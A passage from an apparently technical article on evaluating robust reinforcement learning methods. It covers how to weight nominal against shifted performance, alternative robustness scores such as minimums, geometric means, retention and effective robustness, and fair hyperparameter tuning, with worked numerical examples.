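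Logs of earlier trips can give an estimate of p, but a rough one when shifts are rare. If 6 of 120 independent trips involved a battery pack, the estimate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2.3 to 10.5 per cent. This uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, because A is better at every value in the interval, all of which are far below 0.286.

### Unequal stakes

A fall with a heavy load may injure someone, while a slow walk without one only wastes time. Suppose a point of score in a shifted episode matters k times as much as a point in an ordinary episode. The expected value of an episode, measured in ordinary points, is then

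(1 − p)I + kpS.

Dividing by 1 − p + kp turns this into a weighted average with

w = kp / (1 − p + kp), or equivalently w/(1 − w) = kp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and k = 10, w is 0.5/1.45, or 0.345. This is above 0.286, so B now leads 78.1 to 76.0.

The user may not need an exact value of k. Two methods tie when w/(1 − w) equals the drop in in-distribution performance divided by the gain under shift, which is 10/25 for A and B. With p = 0.05, B scores higher whenever a shifted point matters more than k = 7.6 times as much as an ordinary one. Errors in p also matter more when k is large. At k = 10, the interval for p from 2.3 to 10.5 per cent gives weights from 0.19 to 0.54, and the logs are no longer enough to tell which method is better.

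The factor k compares points of score, not whole episodes. If the return already includes a large penalty for falling, k should cover only the harm that the penalty leaves out, so that the fall isn't counted twice. Using a single k also treats all points scored under shift as equally important. If a score of 60 is safe and a score of 50 is not, a minimum required score may work better.

Different shifts can have different stakes. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) lets a classifier's users set a separate weight for each kind of successful attack. For a robot, heavy loads might occur in 4 per cent of episodes with k = 5, and slippery floors in 1 per cent with k = 30. The products kp are 0.20 and 0.30, which sum to 0.50, so w is again 0.345. Within S, however, slippery floors should get 60 per cent of the weight, even though heavy loads are four times as common.

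Cost curves combine frequency and stakes the same way Provost and Fawcett's slopes do. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes cost curves as plots of a classifier's loss against one quantity that reflects both frequency and stakes.

### Distrust of the model

Sometimes nobody can list the shifts or their frequencies, and the user only suspects that the simulator is wrong for some episodes. Let e be the share of episodes that may come from any environment in an uncertainty set U, while the rest come from the nominal environment P₀. The expected return of policy π is

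(1 − e)J(π, P₀) + e · (average of J(π, P) over the other episodes).

That average cannot be lower than the policy's worst-case return over U, and it equals the worst-case return if all the other episodes come from the worst environment. The lowest possible expected return is therefore

(1 − e)J(π, P₀) + e · min over P in U of J(π, P).

This is a weighted score with w = e if I is the score in the nominal environment and S is the worst-case score. If U includes P₀, the worst-case return never exceeds the nominal return, so the expected return is at least this value when the true share is smaller than e.

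Sessa and colleagues chose their worst-case weight of 0.8 this way, assuming a 20 per cent chance that the human driver does not notice the self-driving car and goes straight ahead. The parameter α in the reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues has a similar function in training and roughly corresponds to 1 − w.

The share e limits how often the simulator can be wrong, and U limits by how much. A user who responds to one doubt by both raising e and enlarging U counts that doubt twice. Grand-Clément describes building U from data by including all transition probabilities close to the observed averages, with a separate limit for each transition based on its number of observations. More data can then justify a smaller U. But data from one building do not show how often the robot will work in a different one, so choosing e requires separate evidence.

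The formula also applies if e is the probability that the simulator is wrong about every episode. With e = 0.05, a company that makes a thousand trips then faces a 5 per cent chance that all of them go badly, instead of expecting about fifty bad trips. The expected return is the same, but the company may consider the risk to all its trips much worse.

### Contamination at every step

Statisticians call a mixture of this kind contamination. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, apply it to single steps instead of whole episodes, using a model that they trace to a 1965 paper by Peter Huber. For each state and action, their R-contamination set contains every distribution of next states of the form

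(1 − R)p + Rq,

where p is the nominal distribution and q can be any distribution at all. The worst q sends the agent straight to the state with the lowest value. The robust update, written here for rewards instead of their costs, is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 − R)·E[V(s′)] + γR·(lowest value of any state) }.

A small R can affect most episodes. At R = 0.01, a 100-step episode has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no contaminated step, so 63 per cent of episodes contain at least one. For that share to be 5 per cent, R would have to be about 0.0005.

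A weight of 0.63 is also wrong, because contamination may occur late in an episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for 100 steps, and a contaminated step makes it fall and earn nothing more. If 1 per cent of episodes come from an environment where it falls after the first step, its expected return is about 99. If every step has a 1 per cent chance of contamination, its expected return is 63.4, which corresponds to a weight of 0.37 on the worst environment. With 1,000-step episodes, the same R corresponds to a weight of 0.90, so converting R into w requires knowing the task.

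Contamination at every step also leads to different policies. The last term in the update above is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Without it, the problem is an ordinary decision problem with the discount factor γ(1 − R) instead of γ, an equivalence that also appears in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022). With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01, a reward 100 steps away counts for 13 per cent of an immediate one instead of 37 per cent. This makes the policy more short-sighted, which doesn't prepare it for a heavier torso. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the smaller discount factor for problems with a fail state of value zero, and recommends keeping the original one for tests in shifted environments.

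The per-step model suits brief, unpredictable disturbances, such as gusts of wind. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for systems that face random perturbations, adversarial attacks or outliers in the samples. The model is also easy to compute with, which is why *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it.

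Wang and Zou tested their method under such disturbances in Taxi, a small simulated task. After each action, the environment moved with a fixed probability to the state with the lowest estimated value. Their method earned more reward than RARL, the adversarial training method. This result is good evidence only for disturbances that affect single steps.

### Equal weights

Many comparisons average I and S with equal weights. Setting w = 0.5 assumes that kp = 1 − p, though it may seem neutral. If 5 per cent of episodes are shifted, a shifted point then matters 19 times as much as an ordinary one, and if 1 per cent are shifted, it matters 99 times as much. If w is read as a measure of distrust, w = 0.5 means that half of all episodes may come from the worst environment in the set. The meaning of equal weights also depends on the scale of the scores.

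Knowing nothing about p doesn't justify equal weights either. Someone who considers every p from 0 to 1 equally likely expects half the episodes to be shifted, which gives w = 0.5 only if the stakes are equal. With k = 10, w is 5/5.5, or about 0.91.

*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) gives ordinary and attacked images equal weight when comparing image classifiers. It tested ten methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With attacks from the AutoAttack suite, only three of the ten can come first, whatever the weight.

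| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images | Weights at which it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.57% | 0% | below 0.118 |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | 0.118 to 0.543 |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | above 0.543 |

B-MTARD, the method the paper proposes, leads RSLAD by 67.8 to 67.5 at w = 0.5, and it also comes first over a wide range of other weights. But if attackers alter only 5 per cent of the images, and errors on altered and unaltered images matter equally, standard training is best. A weaker attack would also change the weights at which one method overtakes another. Under FGSM, for example, B-MTARD beats RSLAD on both kinds of image and so leads it at every weight. The comparison used equal weights to choose which saved version of each network to report, so other versions might do better at other weights.

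### Average and worst-case shifted scores

The frequency of shifted episodes is the right weight for S when S is an average, but not when it is a worst case. Suppose 5 per cent of episodes are shifted, half with a heavy load and half on a slippery floor. In the earlier example, A scores 40 with the heavy load and 70 on the slippery floor, and B scores 80 and 65. Their averages are 55 and 72.5, so with I at 95 and 85, their expected scores are 93.0 and 84.4. Giving the minimum a weight of 0.05 would score A as if every shifted episode had a heavy load, and B as if every one were on a slippery floor. The minimum gives the correct expected scores only with a weight of 0.036 for A and 0.031 for B, so no single weight works for both.

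A user who knows the common shifts but also distrusts the simulator can include both scores. If p is the frequency of the known shifts and e is the share of episodes that could come from anywhere in the uncertainty set, the lowest possible expected score is

(1 − e)[(1 − p)I + p · average S] + e · worst-case S.

With p = 0.05 and e = 0.02, the three weights are 0.931, 0.049 and 0.020.

The choice of summary can also change the weights at which a method wins. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) compares several robust methods on the simulated hopper, with accurate observations and under six kinds of disturbance. Two of the methods, WocaR and SA, had these returns:

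| Summary | WocaR | SA |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 3,629 | 3,518 |
| Average over the six disturbances | 2,532 | 2,285 |
| Worst of the six | 1,171 | 1,286 |

If S is the average, WocaR scores higher than SA at every weight w. If S is the minimum, SA scores higher when w is above 0.49, but the order of the two under the worst disturbance is uncertain because WocaR's result there has a spread of ±1,013. A third method, BAR, did better than both on all three summaries.

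### Uncertainty about the weight

A user who is unsure of w can use its mean. For a fixed policy, I and S do not depend on w, so

E[W(w)] = (1 − E[w])I + E[w]S = W(E[w]).

If w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the expected scores are 78.5 for A and 79 for B, the same as at w = 0.3. A wider spread around the same mean would not change these expected scores.

When p or k is uncertain, the user should average p and kp first and then calculate w. Averaging the possible values of w can give a different answer, because w is not a linear function of p or k. Suppose k is 10 and p is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.095. The two values of w are 0.048 and 0.512, and their mean is 0.280, which favours A. But each value comes from dividing by a different total, so averaging them gives the two cases the wrong importance. The expected value in ordinary points is (1 − E[p])I + E[kp]S. The weight on S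 is therefore 0.5/1.45, or 0.345, which favours B.

Averaging w also fails if frequency and severity vary together. In a mild winter, a robot might make 2 per cent of its trips on ice and score 80 on them. In a harsh winter, it might make 18 per cent of its trips on ice and score 40. Multiplying the average frequency by the average score gives 0.10 × 60 = 6.0 points from icy trips, but the actual average over the two winters is 4.4.

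The spread of w does matter if the user can learn w before choosing a method. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Choosing A if w is 0.1 and B if it is 0.5 gives an expected score of 82.25, compared with 79 for choosing B now. Learning w first is therefore worth up to 3.25 points.

Classifiers raise the same issue, because their users can adjust the decision threshold when costs change. *Technical Note* (2011), a paper on cost curves, explains that the average loss over operating conditions depends on the distribution of those conditions and on the rule for setting the threshold. Similarly, if a user can retrain a robust method at a different strength for each weight, the method's expected score depends on more than the mean of w.

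### Choosing the weight after seeing the results

Anyone who has seen the scores can choose a weight that favours either A or B and that few readers would object to. A leads by 81.25 to 80 at w = 0.25, but B leads by 79 to 78.5 at w = 0.30. Researchers may bias the choice unintentionally, because they may find the arguments for a weight more convincing when it favours their own method.

A selection rule can have a similar effect without an explicit weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained many agents with different settings and first selected some by their nominal performance. It then attacked those agents and reported the one that did best under attack. The evaluation took about 11,000 processor-hours for eight methods in one environment, so there was a practical reason to test fewer agents. But the rule can select an agent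 that would not have the highest weighted average at any weight. If the four methods in the earlier example were four agents and the two with the highest I were kept, those two would be A and C, and the rule would select C for its higher S, even though C never has the highest weighted average. The number of agents kept determines how much nominal performance counts, so researchers should fix it in advance too.

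One remedy is to declare the weight before testing, along with p and k, or e, and the evidence for them. The declaration should also specify the summary used for S and the scale of the scores. Declaring the weight in advance prevents the researcher from fitting it to the results, but doesn't make it the right weight for anyone else.

The other remedy is to report the range of weights over which each method wins. In the four-method example, A wins below 0.286 and B wins above it. Holte (2006) makes a similar case for cost curves in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"*, because they allow a comparison when nobody knows the error costs or the class frequencies. In Holte's example, a larger decision tree is better than a one-level tree when a combined measure of class frequency and error cost is below about 0.45, and worse when it is above.

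Readers can compare such a range with their own estimates. If p is between 2.3 and 10.5 per cent and k = 20, the plausible weights run from 0.32 to 0.70, and B wins at all of them. The length of the range alone does not show which method a user should choose. B wins over 71 per cent of the scale from 0 to 1, but a user whose plausible weights are all below 0.2 should choose A.

### A fixed weight or the user's own

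Xu and Mannor leave the choice to the decision maker. They think there is generally no good way to set the weight in advance, because preferences are usually complicated and hard to write as a formula. A decision maker who sees the efficient policies for all weights can compare their actual returns instead of guessing a number. In the machine-maintenance example, the operator can ask whether a lower worst-case cost is worth the higher nominal cost. The answers to such questions also help to find the weight, since a user who would give up 10 in-distribution points for 25 points under shift puts a weight of at least 0.286 on performance under shift.

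A benchmark has many readers with different needs, and a fixed rule lets them compare results from different papers. It also stops researchers from choosing a favourable weight for each new method. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues combine their shifted tests by a fixed rule that includes equal weights for all tasks. The rule does not set a weight between I and S, but a benchmark could fix that weight for the same reasons. However, any single weight will be wrong for many users. Researchers may also tune their methods to it and neglect methods that would be better at other weights.

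Which argument is stronger depends on who is choosing the weight. Operators picking a policy for their own machines can safely look at the results first, because they gain nothing by favouring one method unfairly. Researchers should commit to a weight beforehand when they present their own method, since they could gain from a weight that favours it. Benchmark maintainers can rank methods at a declared weight and publish each method's I and S, so that an operator with a different p or k can recalculate the ranking.

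## When a different score suits the purpose better

A weighted average assumes that points gained in one condition can make up for points lost in the other at a constant rate. One shifted point is worth w/(1 − w) in-distribution points, or 0.4 at w = 0.286, whether S rises from 5 to 15 or from 85 to 95. This suits a delivery company that adds up the value of thousands of trips, but not a user whose robot is likely to fall on someone if it scores below 45 with a heavy load, because faster walking with a light load can't make up for that risk. Scores without a constant rate can change the ranking of methods A to D, whose scores (I, S) are (95, 40), (85, 65), (90, 50) and (84, 60).

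### A required minimum

Suppose the user requires an S of at least 45 and wants the highest I among the methods that reach it. A is excluded because its S is 40. C has the highest I of the other three, so it is the best choice, although no weight gives it the highest combined score. C remains the best choice for any required minimum above 40 and up to 50, and B is the best choice above 50 and up to 65. No method meets a minimum above 65.

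A required minimum on S can also select every method that a weight below 1 selects. If the user sets the minimum at the weighted winner's S, no other qualifying method can have a higher I, because its weighted average would then be higher than the winner's.

The rule excludes a method with an S of 44.9, however high its I is, and gives no credit for an S above 45. It also depends on how S is summarized, since an average of 50 can include a condition in which the robot scores 20. If the purpose is safety, a direct limit on safety violations is a better choice, because a method can earn a high return while still committing them, as happened in a drawer-opening task.

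### The weight as the price of a requirement

A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on the requirement and maximise

I + λ(S − 45).

λ is the number of in-distribution points that one shifted point is worth. Subtracting 45λ from every method's total doesn't change their order, so the ranking matches that of the weighted average with w = λ/(1 + λ).

The method works well when the user can mix policies. Running B on a fifth of the trips and A on the rest gives an S of exactly 45 and an I of 93. At λ = 0.4, which corresponds to w = 0.286, A, B and all their mixtures tie at 93. Raising the requirement by one point would lower the best achievable I by λ, or 0.4 points. The requirement determines how often to run B, which can't be worked out from λ alone.

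Without mixing, C never scores highest, whatever the multiplier on S. A scores highest below 0.4 but misses the requirement, while B scores highest above 0.4 and exceeds the requirement by 20 points. At 0.4, A and B tie at 93, and C totals 92. C's I of 90 is three points below the mixture's, a difference known as a duality gap. But the mixture meets the requirement only on average, because it runs A, with an S of 40, on four trips in five. If the policy must reach an S of 45 on every trip, C is the right choice.

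### Requirements relative to the best worst case

Statisticians used a rule of this kind long before robust reinforcement learning. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed considering only decision procedures whose maximum risk is within a given amount of the minimax risk, the lowest maximum expected loss that any procedure can achieve. Among these, the user may choose the one with the lowest average risk under a distribution of conditions guessed from previous experience. They showed how to modify Abraham Wald's minimax theory to get similar results for these "restricted Bayes solutions".

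The rule suits a user who partly trusts the simulator but wants protection if it is wrong. The reference conditions then serve as the guessed distribution, and S is the worst-case score. The best S among the four methods is 65, so a user who tolerates a loss of 20 points requires an S of at least 45 and chooses C. A user who tolerates no loss chooses B, and one who tolerates a loss of 25 points or more chooses A.

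Setting a tolerance instead of a fixed minimum guarantees that at least one method qualifies, but when trained methods are compared, the result then depends on which methods are included. If someone adds a method that scores (50, 75), a tolerance of 20 below the best S requires an S of at least 55, and the choice changes from C to B. Hodges and Lehmann's benchmark avoids this problem because it is the best of all possible procedures.

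### A limit on the nominal loss

The requirement can also apply to the reference conditions. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trains image classifiers to minimise worst-case loss while keeping average loss on unaltered images at or below ρ. For methods A to D, the equivalent is to choose the method with the highest S among those that meet a minimum I. C wins if that minimum is above 85 and no higher than 90.

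Many training methods instead add the nominal loss to the robust loss with a fixed weight. Robey objects that the right weight depends on the task, and that classical learning theory guarantees that the combined loss will generalize to new data, but not that each part will. A classifier could therefore meet its target for the combined loss and still do badly on ordinary images.

Robey's algorithm adjusts the weight during training. It works with the total

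worst-case loss + ν(nominal loss − ρ),

where ν is the price of the limit. The algorithm alternates between improving the classifier and updating ν, which rises while the nominal loss is above ρ and falls, though never below zero, when it is below. In the convention used for w, the weight is 1/(1 + ν), because ν applies to the nominal loss. Robey used the same approach to limit a different quantity in a test on coloured digits. Adjusting the price brought that quantity down to its limit of 0.025, whereas a version with a fixed weight did not enforce the limit.

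The theory rules out gaps like the one around C by assuming that, for any mixture of two classifiers' outputs, a third classifier comes close to that mixture. A large network may roughly satisfy this assumption, but a list of four finished methods doesn't.

### The geometric mean and the minimum

Some users want a method that does reasonably well in both conditions but have no particular minimum in mind. Two invented methods, one uneven and one balanced, show how the choice of score matters:

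| Score | (100, 20) | (55, 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | **60** | 55 |
| Geometric mean, √(I × S) | 44.7 | **55** |
| Minimum of I and S | 20 | **55** |

On the weighted average, the uneven method leads when w is below 0.5625. It falls behind on the geometric mean because the relative effect of gains in S and I depends on the current scores. At (100, 20), a small rise in S increases the geometric mean five times as much as an equal rise in I, while at (55, 55) the two have the same effect. Raising the higher score doesn't change the minimum, so the minimum also ranks (55, 55) above (99, 54), which few users would want.

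If I and S are success rates and a job requires one success in each condition, the geometric mean ranks methods by the share of jobs they complete, provided the two attempts are independent. The probability of completing a job is then I × S, and the geometric mean is its square root. The uneven method completes 20 per cent of jobs and the balanced one about 30 per cent.

Multiplying every method's S by a constant can reverse the ranking by weighted average, but not the ranking by geometric mean. The ranking by geometric mean does depend on where zero is set. Adding 200 points to all the scores would put the uneven method ahead, 256.9 to 255. Negative scores make the geometric mean meaningless, since a method with scores of −20 and −45 would get 30.

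B has the highest geometric mean (74.3), followed by D (71.0), C (67.1) and A (61.6). The equally weighted average and the minimum give the same order. C still can't come first at any weight w in the weighted geometric mean, I^(1−w) × S^w. It would need an S above about 50.6 to come first at some weight, compared with 52.5 for the ordinary weighted average.

### Quality and stability in trajectory prediction

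A geometric mean can also combine errors instead of returns. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, use one to compare networks that predict the movements of road users. This is trajectory prediction, not reinforcement learning, but the scores address the same question. The researchers split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three ways, holding out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, the most safety-critical scenes, or unusual road layouts. For each of five error measures, they compare a model with a reference:

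√[(reference's error / model's error on familiar scenes) × (the same ratio on held-out scenes)].

They average this over the error measures and then over the three splits. A result above 1 means that the model does better than the reference. For the quality score, the reference is a naive network that sees neither the map nor other road users. For the stability score, it is the same model trained and tested on a random split, without a deliberate shift. The averages over the three splits are:

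| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive network | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive network ranks last on quality and first on stability. It leads on stability because the held-out roads in the split by road layout were easier for it. Its error in the final predicted position was 7.7 metres on that split and 10.7 metres on the random split. On the other two splits alone, it ranks fourth of five on stability. A stability score can therefore reflect the difficulty of the test set as well as how well the model withstands the shift.

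Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the reference for quality is hard to choose. A constant-speed model is easy to interpret, but it is weak, which leaves less room to distinguish the other models. A trained network is a stronger reference, but a ratio to its error is harder to interpret.

The collision results for AutoBot and Wayformer show why it helps to report the errors themselves. On the safety-critical split, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45 per cent from familiar to held-out scenes, and Wayformer's by 27 per cent. But AutoBot's rate on the held-out scenes was 0.032, less than half of Wayformer's 0.066.

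### Retention

Retention, S/I, is the share of its in-distribution score that a method keeps under shift. It is 42 per cent for A, 76 per cent for B, 56 per cent for C and 71 per cent for D. A weak method that scores (30, 30) has a retention of 100 per cent and ranks above all four, although each of them scores higher in both conditions. It would also rank first on the difference I − S. In the driving tests described earlier, DrQ had a higher retention than SRM, although its return in the hardest weather was only about half as high. A method can also raise its retention by getting worse in the reference conditions. If B's I fell from 85 to 65 with S unchanged, its retention would rise to 100 per cent.

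Retention is useful for finding where a method is fragile. If a policy keeps 90 per cent of its score on a slippery floor and 40 per cent with a heavy load, its developer knows to work on heavy loads. But choosing between methods by retention can favour one that performs badly everywhere.

### Effective and relative robustness

A method may score well under shift just because it is better in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) separate general improvement from robustness itself, using 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions. They first fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on the standard test set, using only classifiers trained without any robustness technique. When the shifted images came from a re-collected version of the standard test set, the curve fitted these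 classifiers almost perfectly.

Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the standard accuracy of classifier f and acc₂ its shifted accuracy. Relative robustness compares a classifier f′ that uses a robustness technique with the same classifier f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In reinforcement learning, relative robustness is simply a robust method's gain over its own standard version.

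Taori and colleagues call a technique useful only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive. To see why, suppose standard methods follow the line S = I − 55, which passes through A. C scores 15 points above the line, which is its effective robustness, and 10 points above A under shift, which is its relative robustness. A weaker method that scores (60, 25) has an effective robustness of 20, higher than C's, but its relative robustness is −15, and A scores higher than it in both conditions.

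The same pattern occurred in tests on video, which scored each classifier on its worst prediction among neighbouring frames. On one dataset, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, meaning they lost less accuracy than their standard accuracy predicted. But those built on ResNet-50, a common network, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better results on the shifted frames. Most techniques in the study gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but not all.

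Effective robustness becomes unreliable when the methods have different training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, with classifiers trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs. The YFCC classifiers mostly appeared more robust when standard accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers did when it was measured on a YFCC test set. In each case, the classifiers that appeared more robust had done worse on the standard test because it was unlike their training data. This lowered the accuracy predicted for them on the shifted test, so their actual accuracy looked better by comparison.

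Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies. They also compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Using both accuracies reduced the ImageNet classifiers' average effective robustness on one shifted test from 3.9 percentage points to 0.6, so most of their apparent robustness had come from the choice of standard test.

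Domain randomisation could give the same false impression for robots. A policy trained over a range of torso masses may score lower at the standard mass than one trained only at that mass, so the curve predicts a low S for it. Adding a second reference score, averaged over the whole range, would reduce the problem. The evaluator would also need enough policies to fit the curve, and four methods are too few.

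### Policies that go on learning

The shift adaptation score (SAS) of Wibowo and colleagues measures how well a policy recovers if it keeps learning after a shift. It combines several measurements, all on a scale from 0 to 1 except for the times:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − Z_end)].

- Z_end is the performance at the end of an observation window that starts at the shift.
- Z_final is the average performance after the shift, moved up to halfway towards the average before it.
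- T is the time until performance reaches a chosen target after its lowest point, and H is the length of the window. T is 0 if no recovery is needed and H if the policy never reaches the target.
- G is the rise from the lowest point to the end of the window.

In their grid world, DQN's SAS was 0.84 after obstacles started to move and 0.53 after its view shifted by one cell. PPO's was 0.39 and 0.73. A third change made the algorithms choose actions from rounded outputs. DQN's average success rate was higher after that change than with moving obstacles (0.87 against 0.80), but its SAS was lower (0.76 against 0.84). The SAS was lower because DQN finished the window at 0.77 instead of 0.91.

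The SAS leaves out how often shifts occur, how much harm they do, and their immediate effect, which Wibowo and colleagues report separately. A deep temporary failure can raise the score. Suppose two policies average 0.9 before the shift and 0.6 after it, end the window at 0.7 and never reach the target. If one never falls below 0.5 and the other falls to 0.1, the first scores 0.56 and the second 0.62, because the second has the larger rebound. A walking robot may get damaged at that low point.

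The recovery target also affects the result. The grid-world study set it at 0.90 for all three algorithms, but PPO had averaged 0.73 before the shift, so it had to do much better than before to count as recovered. The separate measurements are therefore worth reporting alongside the SAS.

### Spread between episodes

Two policies with the same average return can differ in how consistent they are. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85 per cent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Another robot cooks a slightly less good breakfast every day. Their average returns are equal, but most people would probably choose the second. To take this into account, Flageat, Lim and Cully use the lower confidence bound:

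LCB = average return − α × spread.

The spread is how much a single policy's returns vary over many episodes. The user chooses α, and at α = 0 the score is the average return.

Flageat and colleagues tested policies on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with 256 episodes per policy. With noise in the actions, SAC, a standard algorithm, had an average return of 6,752 and a spread of 119, while a method trained partly for consistency averaged 4,790 with a spread of 0.55. SAC scores higher until α reaches about 17, so the consistent method is the better choice only if removing one point of spread is worth more than 17 points of average return. When only the starting position varied, the spreads were 1.70 for SAC and 0.11 for the consistent method, and SAC scored higher until α reached about 1,300. Flageat and colleagues report that the consistent method ranks higher at α = 2,000, but few users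 would give up 2,000 points of return to remove one point of spread.

Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their own median. They chose it because a few unusual episodes hardly affect it, but those may be the episodes the user worries about. Suppose a robot makes a superb breakfast, with a return of 100, on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs, with a return of 0, on the rest. More than half of its returns equal the median of 100, so the spread is 0 and the LCB is 85 at any α. A robot that returns 85 every morning has the same LCB. The first robot's standard deviation is 35.7, so using that as the spread lowers its LCB to 49.3 at α = 1. If rare failures are the concern, the standard deviation or the failure rate is the better choice.

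The spread between episodes is separate from the gap between I and S, because a policy can be erratic in the reference conditions and no worse under shift. A user who cares about both can calculate the LCB in the reference conditions and under shift, and use the results in place of I and S.

### Matching the score to the purpose

| Purpose | Score | Best of A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value over many episodes | Weighted average | A below w = 0.286, B above |
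| A guaranteed level under shift | Highest I among methods with enough S | C for a minimum above 40 and up to 50 |
| A guaranteed level in the reference conditions | Highest S among methods with enough I | C for a minimum above 85 and up to 90 |
| One success needed in each condition | Geometric mean of the success rates | B |
| The weaker condition decides everything | Minimum of I and S | B |
| Finding where a method is fragile | Retention in each test, reported with I and S | Not a score for choosing |
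| Testing whether a technique adds robustness | Effective and relative robustness together | Needs many standard methods |
| Recovery while learning continues | SAS with its separate measurements and the immediate effect | Needs learning curves |
| Consistent results from one episode to the next | Lower confidence bound | Needs the return of each episode |

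## Tuning the methods and estimating how certain a ranking is

A pair of scores such as (85, 65) describes a method at one hyperparameter setting, averaged over a limited number of training runs. A different setting or a different set of runs would give different scores. A ranking therefore depends on how well each method was tuned, and a small lead may be no larger than the variation between runs.

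### Each method is a curve

Most robust methods have a strength setting, such as the radius of the uncertainty set, the size of the attack or the width of the randomisation range. Changing it changes both I and S, so each of these methods produces a curve of (I, S) points.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports part of such a curve for agents that learn together. The non-robust version, with a radius of 0, had a return of 0.366 in the nominal environment and 0.037 under a large shift. The shifted return rose to 0.214 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 at 0.2, so most of the gain came from the first increase, while the nominal return fell to between about 0.33 and 0.35. The version with a radius of 0.1 scores higher than the non-robust one once the weight on the shifted return passes a threshold between 0.08 and 0.17, depending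 on its exact nominal return.

Increasing the strength does not always raise S. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated hopper handled changes in torso mass better as the radius grew up to 0.045, about equally well from 0.045 to 0.075, and worse at 0.12. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) recommends a moderate radius at which the gains level off. That choice is based only on returns under perturbation, which is equivalent to setting w = 1. A user who sets a lower w may prefer a smaller radius.

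### Default settings and tuned settings

Comparing methods at their default strengths can give the wrong winner. Suppose methods E and F each have three strengths, with these invented scores:

| Method and strength | I | S | w = 0.3 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, low | 93 | 48 | 79.5 | 57.0 |
| E, medium (default) | 88 | 60 | 79.6 | 65.6 |
| E, high | 76 | 70 | 74.2 | **71.2** |
| F, low | 94 | 45 | 79.3 | 54.8 |
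| F, medium | 90 | 62 | **81.6** | 67.6 |
| F, high (default) | 80 | 68 | 76.4 | 70.4 |

When both methods use their default strengths, E appears better below w = 0.5 and F above it. When each uses its best strength, F is better below w = 0.667 and E above it. At w = 0.3, for example, E leads by 3.2 points with the defaults, but F leads by 2.0 with the best strengths. The defaults reflect what each designer thought was a sensible strength, so a ranking based on them is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

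In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues use one strength per method and task, so their ranking compares only one point from each method's curve. This is a reasonable way to limit the work in a benchmark with 20 algorithms, but a user with a particular weight should retune the leading candidates for that weight.

### A tuning procedure

A fair comparison tunes every method, including the standard one, in the same way:

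1. Give each method the same number of tuning trials and the same amount of training per trial.
2. Train each candidate setting several times, and measure it in the reference conditions and under a set of validation shifts.
3. For each method, select the setting with the highest W(w) at the declared weight.
4. Train the selected setting again with new random seeds, and measure I and S with test shifts that played no part in the selection.

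The fourth step matters because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will overstate true performance by about 3.1 points on average. With three settings the figure is 1.7, so a method with more trials also has its score overstated by more.

The effect can be much larger in practice. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a two-link arm. With an automatic tuning method and one seed, the average penalty was 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on new seeds. With random search, the penalty rose from 78 on the tuning seed to 137 on new seeds, and from 88 to 99 when three seeds were used for tuning. Using more than three seeds generally didn't help, because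 it made the search harder. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that conclusions about algorithms varied more when hyperparameters were selected using three seeds than when using 100.

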